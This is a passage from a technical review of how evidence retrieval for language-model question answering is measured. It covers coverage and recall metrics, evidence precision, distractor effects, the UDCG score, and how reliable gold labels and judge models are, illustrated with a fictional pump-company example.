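On "inference" questions, the hardest of the three types, the top ten passages contained all the gold facts only 8% of the time.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the gap between 82% any-item recall and 19% full coverage to a structural limit of similarity search, which cannot predict which combination of passages a question needs. This limit may contribute, but a large gap would be expected even without it, because full coverage requires finding every fact. If facts were found independently and with equal probability, any-item recall of 82% would imply full coverage of 33% for questions with two facts, 8% for three and 1% for four. The measured 19% falls within that range.

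Passage length also affected coverage. With the same embedding model, full coverage at 50 passages dropped from 57% to 38% when the researchers used single sentences instead of 256-token windows. Fifty windows contain far more text than fifty sentences, so this comparison doesn't show that windows are better for a given prompt length.

They then gave the retrieved passages to three readers, on a pilot sample of 50 questions. For comparison, each reader also answered from a long prompt containing every article with gold evidence plus 20 other articles, in random order. These are the shares of correct answers when the prompt also asked for citations:

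| | 10 passages | 200 passages | Gold articles plus 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |
| *Questions with all gold facts in the prompt* | *28%* | *90%* | *100%* |

The researchers stress that the two conditions used different pools of candidates. The retriever had to search all 609 articles, while the long prompt always included the right ones among a couple of dozen. The difference of 26 to 34 points between the first and last columns therefore partly reflects the difficulty of finding the right articles, and it doesn't measure how retrieval compares with long prompts in general.

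With 50 questions, each one counts for two percentage points. The pilot questions also seem easier to cover than the full set, since ten passages gave full coverage on 28% of them, compared with 19% overall. A later run on 200 questions with three open-weight readers showed the same pattern. GLM-5.2, the best of the three, answered 52.5% correctly from ten passages, 74% from 200 passages and 88.5% from the long prompt.

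In every row, accuracy with ten passages is well above the share of questions with full coverage. GPT-5 was right on 60% of the questions, but only 28% had all their gold facts in the prompt, so it answered at least 32% of the questions correctly with an incomplete pack. Coverage of a single list of gold facts can't show how many of those answers came from the model's memory and how many from unlabeled text in the pack.

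### Allowing more than one set of evidence

The same answer can often be supported by different sets of passages. For example, the trade magazine article that dates the move of the Orla's maker is enough by itself. If the article were added to the two gold passages, a pack containing only the article would have a recall of 1/3, even though it supports the answer.

KILT, a benchmark of eleven datasets that all use one snapshot of Wikipedia, handles this by grouping the evidence into sets. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, call each group a provenance set. All the pages in a set are needed together, but different sets are alternatives. Recall is

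Recall@*k* = *w* / *n*

where *n* is the number of distinct sets for the question and *w* is the number of sets that are complete within the top *k* pages. The Orla question would have two sets, one with the product sheet and the company history and the other with the magazine article. Half of the first set counts for nothing.

KILT's recall gives a pack that contains only the magazine article a score of 1/2, although the reader has everything it needs, because full recall requires finding every alternative. KILT also removes a set's other pages from the ranking before placing the set at the rank of its lowest page. In the original Orla ranking, the product sheet was first and the company history eighth. Removing the product sheet moves the history up to seventh, so the set counts as complete at *k* = 7, but a reader given the top seven passages would not have the history. For questions that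 need several pages, KILT's recall can therefore slightly overstate what the reader receives.

A newer measure asks only whether any one set is complete. Prasad, Nagendra and Raghavan (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems*, define the completion rank of a question as

*t* = min over sets (max over passages in the set (rank of the passage))

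The inner maximum is the rank at which a set becomes complete, and the outer minimum is the lowest such rank among the sets. Complete-evidence recall at *k* is the share of questions with *t* ≤ *k*. If the magazine article were twelfth in the Orla ranking, the two sets would be complete at ranks 8 and 12, so *t* would be 8. The question would count as covered in a pack of ten but not in a pack of five.

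Prasad and colleagues applied this measure to 34 questions about classical Indian texts, for which annotators had listed 401 alternative sets, about twelve per question. With so many alternatives, a system would have to retrieve much text that no reader needs in order to score well on average recall over every relevant passage. On the 15 questions that required several linked passages, a dense retriever completed a set within the top 20 for eight questions, a knowledge graph for nine, and the two combined for ten. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the measure fits the reader's needs better than *w*/*n* does.

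### Counting claims in the reference answer

Listing every acceptable passage by hand is slow. Claim-based measures avoid this by checking which claims in the reference answer the retrieved passages support. Any passage that states the fact then counts, even if no annotator has seen it.

Ragas, an open-source library for evaluating retrieval systems, calls its coverage metric context recall. According to Ragas' *Context Recall*, a judge model breaks the reference answer into claims and checks whether the retrieved text supports each one. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total. The reference answer stands in for labeled passages, which take much longer to prepare.

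RagChecker uses almost the same procedure and calls the result claim recall. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RagChecker*, separate it into two components, an extractor that turns a text into a list of claims and a checker that decides whether a reference text entails a claim. They used Llama 3 70B for both. On the Orla question the steps would be:

1. Take the reference answer, "Haldry Marine, which makes the Orla, moved its head office in 2014."
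2. Extract the claims: Haldry Marine makes the Orla, and Haldry Marine moved its head office in 2014.
3. Check each claim against the pack. The original top-five pack entails the first but not the second.
4. Divide the supported claims by all the claims, which gives 1/2.

Claim recall depends heavily on the wording of the reference answer. If the answer were "Haldry Marine moved its head office in 2014", there would be only one claim, and a pack containing just the company history would score 1 even though nothing in it connects Haldry to the Orla. Claim recall covers the statements in the answer, and a multi-document question often relies on a linking fact that the answer leaves out. A bare "2014" is even worse, since it is hardly a claim. Ru and colleagues expanded short reference answers into longer ones for their benchmark of 4,162 questions in ten subject areas, using GPT-4 for several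 of them.

The scores also depend on the judge model. In an example from the Ragas documentation, the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, the reference answer is that it is in Paris, and the only retrieved sentence is "Paris is the capital of France." The printed score is 1.0, although the sentence doesn't mention the tower. The judge probably used its own knowledge, which a measure of retrieved evidence must exclude. Ragas also offers versions without a judge, which compare the retrieved passages or their identifiers with a gold list. These avoid that error but again require labels.

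Claim recall is still useful for comparing retrievers under one judge and one set of reference answers. Averaged over the ten subject areas, it was 74.0% for BM25 and 83.5% for the dense retriever E5-Mistral. In a separate experiment, Ru and colleagues raised claim recall from 61.5% to 77.6% by retrieving 20 passages instead of five, and from 70.3% to 77.6% by doubling the passage size from 150 to 300 tokens. Both changes put more text in the prompt, so the higher recall is unsurprising. Increasing the overlap between neighbouring passages made almost no difference, because the extra hits mostly repeated the same information.

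These scores give partial credit, unlike the sufficient-context label of Joren and colleagues, which gives one yes-or-no verdict on the whole pack.

### When full coverage is a ceiling

If a necessary fact is missing from the pack, a reader can't derive the answer from the pack alone. Full coverage, *C*, is therefore an upper limit on the share of grounded correct answers, meaning correct answers that the retrieved text fully supports, under two conditions stated by Banerjee and colleagues. The annotations must be exhaustive, so that no unlabeled text could supply the same evidence, and every annotated fact must be necessary. Overall answer correctness can still exceed *C* because it also counts correct answers that the retrieved text doesn't fully support.

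Redundant gold facts violate the second condition. For the question "Did either Haldry Marine or Ostrey Pumps move its head office after 2012?", annotators would probably mark both moves, in 2014 and 2017, as gold evidence. Either move is enough for a "yes", so a pack containing only one of them fully supports the answer, but all-item recall scores it as a failure.

The first fails when annotation is incomplete. If nobody labeled the trade magazine article as evidence, a reader can give a fully supported answer from a pack whose measured recall is zero. This is common on Wikipedia, where many pages repeat the same facts. Petroni and colleagues paid annotators to look for further evidence for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and the average number of gold pages per question rose from 1 to 1.57. They still warn that their provenance labels may be incomplete. With either kind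 of faulty label, measured coverage is too low to serve as a ceiling.

Document-level labels, by contrast, can overstate coverage. If every document is necessary, document coverage does set an upper limit on grounded answers, but that limit may be far too high, as in the pack with the wrong passage from the company history.

The ceiling also fails if the grounding score uses a different list of facts from the coverage score. On MultiHop-RAG, Banerjee and colleagues counted an answer as jointly correct if it was right and cited every gold line in the prompt. With four passages per question, GPT-5 met this standard on 34% of the pilot questions, although only 14% had all their gold facts in the prompt. This was possible because the rule didn't require citations for gold facts that the retriever missed. If the retriever found only one of a question's three gold facts, a correct answer citing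 that one line still counted as jointly correct.

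## How is the rejection of plausible but non-supporting passages measured?

Full coverage does not measure what else is in the pack. The top ten passages for the Orla question include both gold passages and eight near misses, at least two of which give the wrong year. Evidence precision counts the near misses but treats them all as equally harmful.

### Why similarity search attracts near misses

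A question often resembles other text about its subject more than it resembles its answer. The Orla question mentions a pump, a maker and a head office, but not 2014. Repeating those words may therefore make a passage much more similar to the question, while giving the year adds little.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of passages that differed in one respect, using 250 questions per comparison. In one comparison, both passages opened with a sentence about the right entity, but only one of those sentences contained the answer. Contriever, a dense retriever trained without labeled questions, tended to score the passage without the answer higher. Retrievers trained on labeled questions did better, but they also favored passages that were short, repeated the entity's name, or spelled it exactly as the question did.

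The researchers then combined these features in pairs of passages. When the question was who published *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one passage repeated the game's title and mentioned its mixed reviews. The other named Ubisoft as the publisher in the middle of a description of a Nigerian town. Even the best retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher in less than 10% of such pairs. Few real documents are this awkward, so the figure is a worst case.

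Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found another source of near misses in eight dense retrievers, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding. The retrievers gave higher scores to passages that named an answer that was likely according to the model, even when the passages stated the wrong relation. For example, if a model associates a composer with Vienna, a passage saying that the composer died there could rank highly for a question about the composer's birthplace.

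A better retriever can raise precision and still return irrelevant passages that are more likely to mislead the reader. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, estimated how likely each irrelevant passage was to do so. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more misleading than those further down, and with a reranker added, those in the top five were more misleading still. An irrelevant passage has to look like evidence to be ranked highly by both the retriever and the reranker, so the few that are ranked highly are the hardest for the reader to reject.

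### Kinds of near miss

Near misses fail to support an answer for different reasons. These are examples for the Orla question:

| Kind | Example | Why it does not support "2014" |
|---|---|---|
| Right entity, wrong fact | Haldry Marine opened a second factory in 2009 | The year belongs to another event |
| Right topic, wrong entity | Corvane Pumps moved its head office in 2011 | The year belongs to another firm |
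| Outdated version | A notice from 2012: Haldry Marine will move its head office in 2013 | The firm later postponed the move |
| Partial support | The firm later moved its head office to Port Senn | The passage gives no year |

The first three are risky because each contains a year that a careless reader could repeat. The last contains no wrong answer to copy, but it may encourage a guess.

Outdated passages are a particular problem because they were once correct. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that giving a model only an outdated passage was riskier than giving it no relevant passage, because models often repeated the outdated information with confidence. But outdated passages can also make a test too easy. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), Hu, Singh and colleagues found that nearly all the distractors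 in two earlier test sets were older than the gold documents, so a reader could succeed just by trusting the newest document. Their own test set includes distractors that are newer than the gold document but answer a slightly different question. For a question about the record for Album of the Year wins, one distractor was a 2026 statement about the record among artists only.

The wording of a plausible but non-supporting passage can also affect whether a model rejects it. Amiraz and colleagues asked which film features Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". They supplied one passage with the right answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and another that mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to call it a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

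### What evidence precision depends on

Precision depends heavily on the unit of text. Suppose a system returns the whole product sheet and the whole company history for the Orla question. The sheet is three passages long and the history is 37, and only two of the 40 passages support the answer, so precision is 5%. If documents are counted instead, precision is 100% for the same text. Using longer passages similarly raises precision, because a passage counts as support if it contains one supporting sentence, however much unrelated text surrounds it.

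So a system that returns whole documents can have very low precision and still be useful. It has full coverage in this example, and a capable reader can find two sentences in 40 passages. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues on research papers, GPT-5 did better on the answerable questions with 11 complete papers than with three retrieved paragraphs, although only one of the papers was the subject of the question. Low precision adds reading time and opportunities for error, but missing evidence did more harm in that experiment.

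Pack size also puts a ceiling on precision. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (Dallaire, 2025) corrects for this by grading passages from 1 to 5 and dividing the total weight of the retrieved set by the highest total possible at that size. With yes-or-no labels, however, this correction removes the penalty for near misses, because dividing precision by its ceiling gives recall whenever the pack is at least as large as the gold set. The top-five Orla pack has a precision of 1/5 and a ceiling of 2/5, so it scores 1/2, the same as its recall. The top-ten pack has a precision of 1/5 and a ceiling of 1/5, so it scores 1, again the same as its recall.

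How duplicates are counted can also change the score. A pack with five copies of the product sheet would have a precision of 1 if every copy counted as support, even though the pack doesn't include the year. The same weakness affects nDCG, a standard ranking measure that adds up the relevance of the retrieved passages, gives less weight to lower positions and divides by the score of the ideal order. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of five documents that have a perfect nDCG even though they include two pairs of documents with repeated content, one document contains factual errors, and key information is missing. The paper instead has a judge model score the set separately for redundancy, conflict, completeness and other properties, including density (whether useful content makes up most of each document).

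Background passages are harder to classify. A history of Haldry Marine's early years in Aldmouth helps a reader understand the move, but a strict annotator would reject it. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with partial credit. It splits the question into sub-questions and gives each passage a score *r*, the share of the sub-questions that the passage covers. The precision of a pack of *k* passages is then the average of these scores:

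coverage-aware precision = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ) / *k*

The Orla question has two sub-questions: which firm makes the pump and when that firm moved. The product sheet answers one and the company history answers the other, so a pack of just those two passages scores 1/2, even though it contains all the evidence and nothing else. Five copies of the product sheet would also score 1/2. The measure suits questions that a single passage can answer, but it understates the precision of a good pack when the evidence is spread across documents.

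### Distractor avoidance in Dr-CiK

Another approach is to add plausible but non-supporting documents, called distractors, to the collection and count how many a system picks up. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) does this for research agents, which search repeatedly and write a report. Each of its 279 tasks asks the agent to forecast a series of numbers, such as weekly new unemployment claims, by finding documents that explain what will happen next. The tasks share one collection of 10,342 documents, of which 6,975 are distractors.

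The distractors come in five kinds, with equal numbers of each. For the unemployment task, they include:

- **Off-entity:** a report on claims in a different workforce registry.
- **Off-variable:** a document about enrolment in retraining programmes.
- **Off-window:** an account of interest-rate rises in 2015 and 2016, before the period in question.
- **Counterfactual history:** a claim that the peaks in the series are shrinking, which the numbers contradict.
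- **Irrelevant:** a manual on how to submit employment records.

Write *Q* for the set of documents that the agent's report cites and *D* for the distractors. For each task,

distractor avoidance = 1 − |*Q* ∩ *D*| / |*Q*|

Distractor avoidance is the share of cited documents that are not planted distractors, while precision is the share that support the answer. Suppose an agent cites ten documents, of which two support the forecast, three are planted distractors and five are neither. Its distractor avoidance is 0.7, but its precision is 0.2.

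An agent can therefore score high on avoidance while finding very little useful evidence. In a small experiment on 15 tasks, a simple agent that searched once had a distractor avoidance of 72.7%, but it cited only 7.1% of the supporting documents. Conversely, when the researchers replaced the collection with the original short texts from which they had built the tasks, Codex, OpenAI's agent, found every supporting document but had an avoidance of only 9.4%. That collection contained many near-duplicates of each text, and the agent could not tell them apart.

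On all 279 tasks, Codex scored 42.3% for avoidance and cited 50.6% of the supporting documents. The other four agents scored between 21% and 29% for avoidance and cited no more than 10% of the supporting documents. Distractors make up about 67% of the collection, so an agent that cited documents at random would score about 33% for avoidance. Four of the five agents did worse than that, which would be expected if search is more likely to return text written to resemble evidence.

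The average also combines very different results for different kinds of distractor. Codex cited 78% of the counterfactual-history documents in the collection. Agents cited off-entity and irrelevant documents much less often. To reject a counterfactual history, an agent has to check it against the numbers, not just compare names or dates.

The average excludes tasks in which the agent cites nothing, so an agent can protect its score by not citing anything on difficult ones. The measure also depends on which distractors the designers planted. Even a perfect score would not guarantee a usable pack. When the researchers gave a Gemini model all the supporting documents for a task and no distractors, its forecasts were worse than with no text at all. A short list of the facts in those documents cut the forecasting error to about half the no-text level.

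### Why equal precision can hide unequal harm

Precision and distractor avoidance both count items, so a passage that no reader would believe counts the same as one that fools most readers. Amiraz and colleagues measure the difference with a passage's distracting effect. They show a model the question and one irrelevant passage, with instructions to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if it does not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is the probability that the model answers anyway:

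DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE" given *q* and *p*

A value near 0 means the model almost always abstains, and a value near 1 means it almost always answers. The probability comes from the model's output distribution, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. However, a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which would give even a harmless passage a high value. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, since memory should affect them all similarly.

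They then tested whether the score predicts a drop in accuracy when the right evidence is also in the prompt. They gave seven models the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions, either alone or with one irrelevant passage. They called the irrelevant passage a weak distractor if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and a hard distractor if it was above 0.8. Llama 3.3 70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 75.2% with a hard one. Across the seven models, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points.

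Trappolini and colleagues ran a similar test with packs of five, each containing one relevant passage and four distractors. Precision was 0.2 in every case, but accuracy depended on the type of distractor:

| Reader | Four weak distractors | Four hard distractors | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.1% | 75.6% | 5.6 |
| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 82.2% | 7.2 |
| Llama 70B | 90.3% | 83.5% | 6.8 |
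| Gemma 4B | 84.0% | 78.9% | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 82.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 87.8% | 78.7% | 9.1 |

Even with four hard distractors, every reader used the relevant passage correctly in at least three out of four cases. The distractors noticeably lowered performance, but much less than removing the relevant passage would have.

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues found that related passages without the answer lowered accuracy, while random passages did not and sometimes raised it. Hua, Castellucci and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on 2,889 questions in *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026). Phi-4 answered 91.4% correctly when the gold passage came with four random passages and 87.0% when it came with the retriever's top four. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 88.2% and 80.3%.

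Random text is not always harmless, though. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added either a random document or a misleading text that a language model had written for the specific question. These are the accuracies on two sets of questions that need several documents:

| Reader | Test set | No distractor | Random document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
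| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultiHop-RAG | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultiHop-RAG | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MuSiQue | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MultiHop-RAG | 70.0% | 41.0% | 63.3% |

Random documents lowered accuracy in every row, and for DeepSeek-R1 on MultiHop-RAG they did more harm than the misleading text. The very large drops for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably exceed what ordinary search results would cause, because a model wrote the misleading texts to resemble each question. But the same text hardly affected gpt-oss-120b on MultiHop-RAG, so the harm depends on the model reading the passage as well as on the passage itself.

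The first near misses added to a prompt can also lower accuracy more than later ones. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, placed one gold passage in a prompt of 128,000 tokens and varied the filler around it. Some of the filler was related passages without the answer, and the rest was either random Wikipedia text or one unrelated sentence repeated. Precision stayed at about 0.1% because there was one gold passage among roughly a thousand. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of related passages in the filler rose from zero to 10%, and much more slowly after that. In one case, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy occurred within that first 10%.

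Gao and colleagues explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens in its prompt. The weights add up to 1, so every passage competes with the gold one. If *x* is the share of related passages in the filler, the attention left for the gold passage is

attention on gold = 1 / (1 + (1 − *x*)·*a* + *x*·*b* + *c*)

where *a* is the pull of the filler if it were all unrelated text, *b* is its pull if it were all related text, and *c* is the pull of everything else in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, *b* was on average about 340 times *a*. At *x* = 0.1, related passages therefore account for 34 / (34 + 0.9), or about 97%, of the filler's pull, and adding more of them changes little.

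Removing half of the near misses may therefore help very little. When the researchers shortened the prompt in stages, deleting related passages helped no more than deleting random ones until almost no related passages were left. Most of the gain came from the shorter prompt. They advise designers to prioritize retrieval precision over recall, but this advice doesn't transfer easily to multi-document questions with small packs. In their prompts, "the first 10%" meant around a hundred near misses, whereas losing one gold passage from the Orla pack would make the answer impossible to derive.

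### UDCG, a score that penalises distraction

Trappolini and colleagues combined support and distraction in one measure, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG). Each passage has a utility *u*, whose size is the probability that the reader answers when shown only that passage. The utility is positive if the passage contains the answer and negative if it does not, so for an irrelevant passage it is minus the distracting effect. For a pack of *k* passages,

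UDCG = σ( (sum of positive utilities) / *k* + γ × (sum of negative utilities) / *k* )

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) and γ sets the weight of the distractors. The researchers used γ = 1/3, so it takes three fully distracting passages to cancel one fully useful one.

Suppose two packs of five passages each contain one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9. The other four passages each have a utility of −0.1 in the first pack and −0.9 in the second.

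| | Four weak distractors | Four hard distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Positive part | 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 | 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 |
| Negative part | (1/3) × (−0.4) / 5 ≈ −0.027 | (1/3) × (−3.6) / 5 = −0.24 |
| Sum | 0.153 | −0.06 |
| **UDCG** | **0.54** | **0.49** |
| Precision | 0.2 | 0.2 |

UDCG separates the two packs, but its values are hard to interpret. With γ = 1/3, it can only range from about 0.42 to 0.73. A pack of five passages with no effect on the reader scores exactly 0.5, which is higher than the pack with the relevant passage and four hard distractors. Yet readers given packs like the latter answered correctly 76–84% of the time in the test above, whereas a reader given five useless passages could only abstain or rely on memory.

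To see how well UDCG predicts answers, the researchers made ten packs of five passages for each question and ranked them by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. They compared this ranking with each measure's ranking using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over six readers and five test sets, the correlation was 0.64 for UDCG and 0.54 for nDCG, a relative gain of about 18%. The paper reports a gain of 36%, which its own table does not support as an average.

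Plain precision reached 0.58, already better than nDCG, so part of UDCG's advantage comes simply from ignoring the order of the passages. The results on Natural Questions, averaged over the six readers, show what each further step adds:

| Measure | Correlation with answer outcome |
|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.52 |
| Precision | 0.55 |
| UDCG without the distractor penalty | 0.58 |
| Full UDCG | 0.61 |

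The penalty for distractors accounts for less than a third of the total improvement, but its practical value is clearer when no good evidence is available. The researchers used an ideal reranker to choose five passages from 25, either by relevance alone or by utility. Choosing by utility raised Llama 70B's correct answers from 78.4% to 80.2%. Its wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, mostly because it abstained more often.

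These results come from readers with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and five of the six had at most 8 billion. Newer and larger models may be misled less often by the same distractors, but Hu and colleagues found that conflicting evidence often misled GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on fast-changing topics, even when they had retrieved everything needed to answer.

The questions were also mostly about single facts, and the definition of relevance doesn't work well for other kinds of questions. Trappolini and colleagues count a passage as relevant only if it contains the information needed to answer the question. The Orla product sheet gives no year, so it would not count as relevant, and UDCG would treat half of the gold evidence as a potential distractor. Trappolini and colleagues say they did not test questions that link several documents.

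A passage's utility also depends on the model reading it. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Models tend to agree on which passages are more distracting, but a value measured for one model can't be used for another. Calculating these values also requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

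## How far can the evidence labels and the judges be trusted?

Every recall or precision score comes from comparing a pack with a list of gold evidence, and in many tests a judge model makes the comparison. The score can be wrong because the list is incomplete or because the judge makes a mistake.

### Who makes the labels

Expert labels take the most work. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) defined the evidence for 200 medical questions as a list of must-have statements, each a single fact that an adequate answer needs. Medical students compared each question's top 16 passages with every statement on its list, making 30,784 judgments for 1,924 statements. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) mentions another test set that took 12,000 hours to annotate.

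An expert's list reflects one view of what an answer needs. For half of the medical questions, GPT-4o chose the must-have statements from an expert's written explanation. When a medical student did the same task for 293 statements from seven of these questions, the student and GPT-4o agreed on 80.9% of them. Labelers who disagree this often will compute different recall for the same pack.

Nobody can read a whole collection for every question, so search evaluations usually rely on pooling. Assessors read only the documents that the participating systems retrieved, and everything else counts as irrelevant. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) uses the 2009 Wikipedia test collection, whose pool was drawn from 172 submissions. Pooling puts later systems at a disadvantage if they search differently, because they may find relevant documents that no assessor read.

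Crowd workers are cheaper than experts, but they may not know the subject, and companies often can't show them confidential documents. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions while looking at Wikipedia paragraphs and marked the sentences they had used. A person who writes a question with the passage in view tends to borrow its words, which makes the passage easier to find than it would be for a real user's question.

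A language model that writes questions from chosen passages can also reuse the passages' wording. CoverSynth, which generates test sets this way, therefore sends a question back for rewriting when it shares too many words with its source. Software also checks that every gold quote appears word for word in the document. This rules out invented quotes, but a genuine quote may still fail to support the answer.

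Generated labels can also miss evidence in documents that the labeling model was not shown. For AuthTrace, Wu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 either a single article or a group of five or eight articles on one theme, and asked for questions, answers and supporting quotes. Each author had between 64 and 305 articles in the collection, but the model did not see the author's other articles. If one of those made the same point, it was not labeled as gold evidence.

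### What missing labels do

Suppose the Orla collection also contains a dealer's catalogue that names Haldry Marine as the pump's maker, and an official register that records the firm's move in 2014. The annotators labeled only the product sheet and the company history. Each of these packs has two useful passages and three near misses:

| Useful passages in the pack | Measured recall | Measured precision | True precision | Enough to derive 2014? |
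|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product sheet, company history | 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Catalogue, register | 0 | 0 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Product sheet, register | 1/2 | 1/5 | 2/5 | Yes |

The packs are equally good, but a retriever that returned the second would look useless, and a correct answer based on it would look like a guess.

Adding the catalogue and the register as a second evidence set would correct the second row but not the third, where the pack holds half of each set. To correct the third row as well, annotators would have to list all four combinations or attach the alternatives to each fact instead of to the question.

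Missing labels can badly distort the split by coverage. Suppose 80 of 100 questions have complete evidence in the pack. The reader answers 72 of those correctly and 2 of the other 20, so accuracy without full coverage, *a*₀, is 2/20, or 10%. If the labels miss the evidence for 20 of the covered questions, and the reader answered 18 of those correctly, measured coverage falls from 80% to 60% and measured *a*₀ rises to 20/40, or 50%. The system then seems to answer half of the uncovered questions from memory, although it has not changed.

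AuthTrace reduces this problem slightly because its judge model accepts a passage that is essentially equivalent to a gold quote, even if the passage comes from another article. However, a passage that supports the answer through a different fact still counts as a near miss.

### Testing the labels with a reader

Sharma and colleagues test gold evidence by giving it to a strong reader, Claude Opus 5, and changing what the reader sees. They compute three rates:

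sufficiency = questions answered correctly from the gold evidence alone / questions tested

uniqueness = sufficient questions answered wrongly from distractors alone / sufficient questions

necessity = gold quotes whose removal makes the answer wrong / gold quotes in sufficient questions

A question is sufficient if the reader answers it correctly from its gold evidence. The distractors are the three passages outside the gold evidence that share the most words with it. If the reader can answer the question from the distractors, they may contain unlabeled evidence.

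| Collection | Questions from | Sufficiency | Uniqueness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company wiki pages | CoverSynth | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| | People | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| IBM support notes | CoverSynth | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| | People | 0.61 | 0.96 | – |
| Fictional company policies | CoverSynth | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| | People | 0.90 | 0.97 | – |
| Legal files | CoverSynth | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
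| US federal regulations | CoverSynth | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

(The dashes mark sets with one gold quote per question, where necessity is 1 by definition.)

Human labels do not guarantee quality. On the IBM notes, the reader failed 39% of the human-written questions even when given the gold evidence. An oracle condition on such a set would count some errors caused by the labels as reader errors, but this test can't show how many, because the reader also makes mistakes.

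The legal files have the lowest uniqueness, 0.68, because different clients' documents contain nearly identical text. For about a third of the sufficient questions there, the reader could answer from passages that the labels treat as irrelevant. A high uniqueness score is weaker evidence than a low one because it covers only three passages per question and could miss a passage that supports the answer in different words.

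Necessity of 0.49 to 0.67 means that the reader could do without a third to a half of the gold quotes. If those quotes are redundant, requiring full coverage is too strict. But Sharma and colleagues warn that a bridge passage may help a system find an answer and still be unnecessary to a reader who already has the final passage. For example, a reader with only the company history would probably still answer "2014", so the Orla product sheet would count as unnecessary in this test, even though a search that starts from "Orla" needs it to reach Haldry Marine.

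Bridge passages probably explain little of the 0.49 on company policies, because only 11 of the 100 answerable questions there have such a chain. Many of the extra quotes are more likely redundant.

### How often people and judges agree

Wu and colleagues checked by hand whether a random 200 of AuthTrace's 2,099 questions were well formed, and whether their quotes supported the reference answers and came from the stated documents. They found 97.0% valid. In the other six, the quotes did not fully support the reference answer. The team did not check whether other articles also contained the evidence, so the 97.0% does not measure missing labels.

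One annotator reviewed 1,000 of the judge model's recall decisions and 1,000 of its precision decisions. The annotator agreed with 91.2% of the recall decisions and 88.4% of the precision decisions.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a passage really supports the answer. If a human accepted 10% of passages, a judge that rejected every passage would agree with the human 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

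κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so a judge that rejected everything would score 0. Wu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for answer correctness, based on 200 answers, but none for the recall and precision decisions.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and has the same end points. In the medical study, different annotators labeled a random part of the material again without seeing the original labels:

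| Decision | Items labeled twice | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage support the must-have statement? | 1,280 | 0.757 | 0.638–0.852 |
| Does the response cover the must-have statement? | 328 | 0.742 | 0.666–0.812 |
| Is the response's statement factual? | 972 | 0.512 | 0.372–0.636 |

The experts agreed much better on evidence than on factuality. Checking a passage against a written statement is mostly careful reading, while judging a medical claim takes clinical knowledge that doctors apply differently. To limit the effect of disagreement on comparisons, Kim and colleagues had the same annotator grade all four responses to a question. The alpha of 0.757 takes the list of must-have statements as given, so it doesn't measure disagreement about what belongs on the list.

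### What judge errors do to a low precision score

Let *p* be the true precision, *s* the share of supporting passages that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of non-supporting passages that it wrongly accepts. Then

measured precision = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

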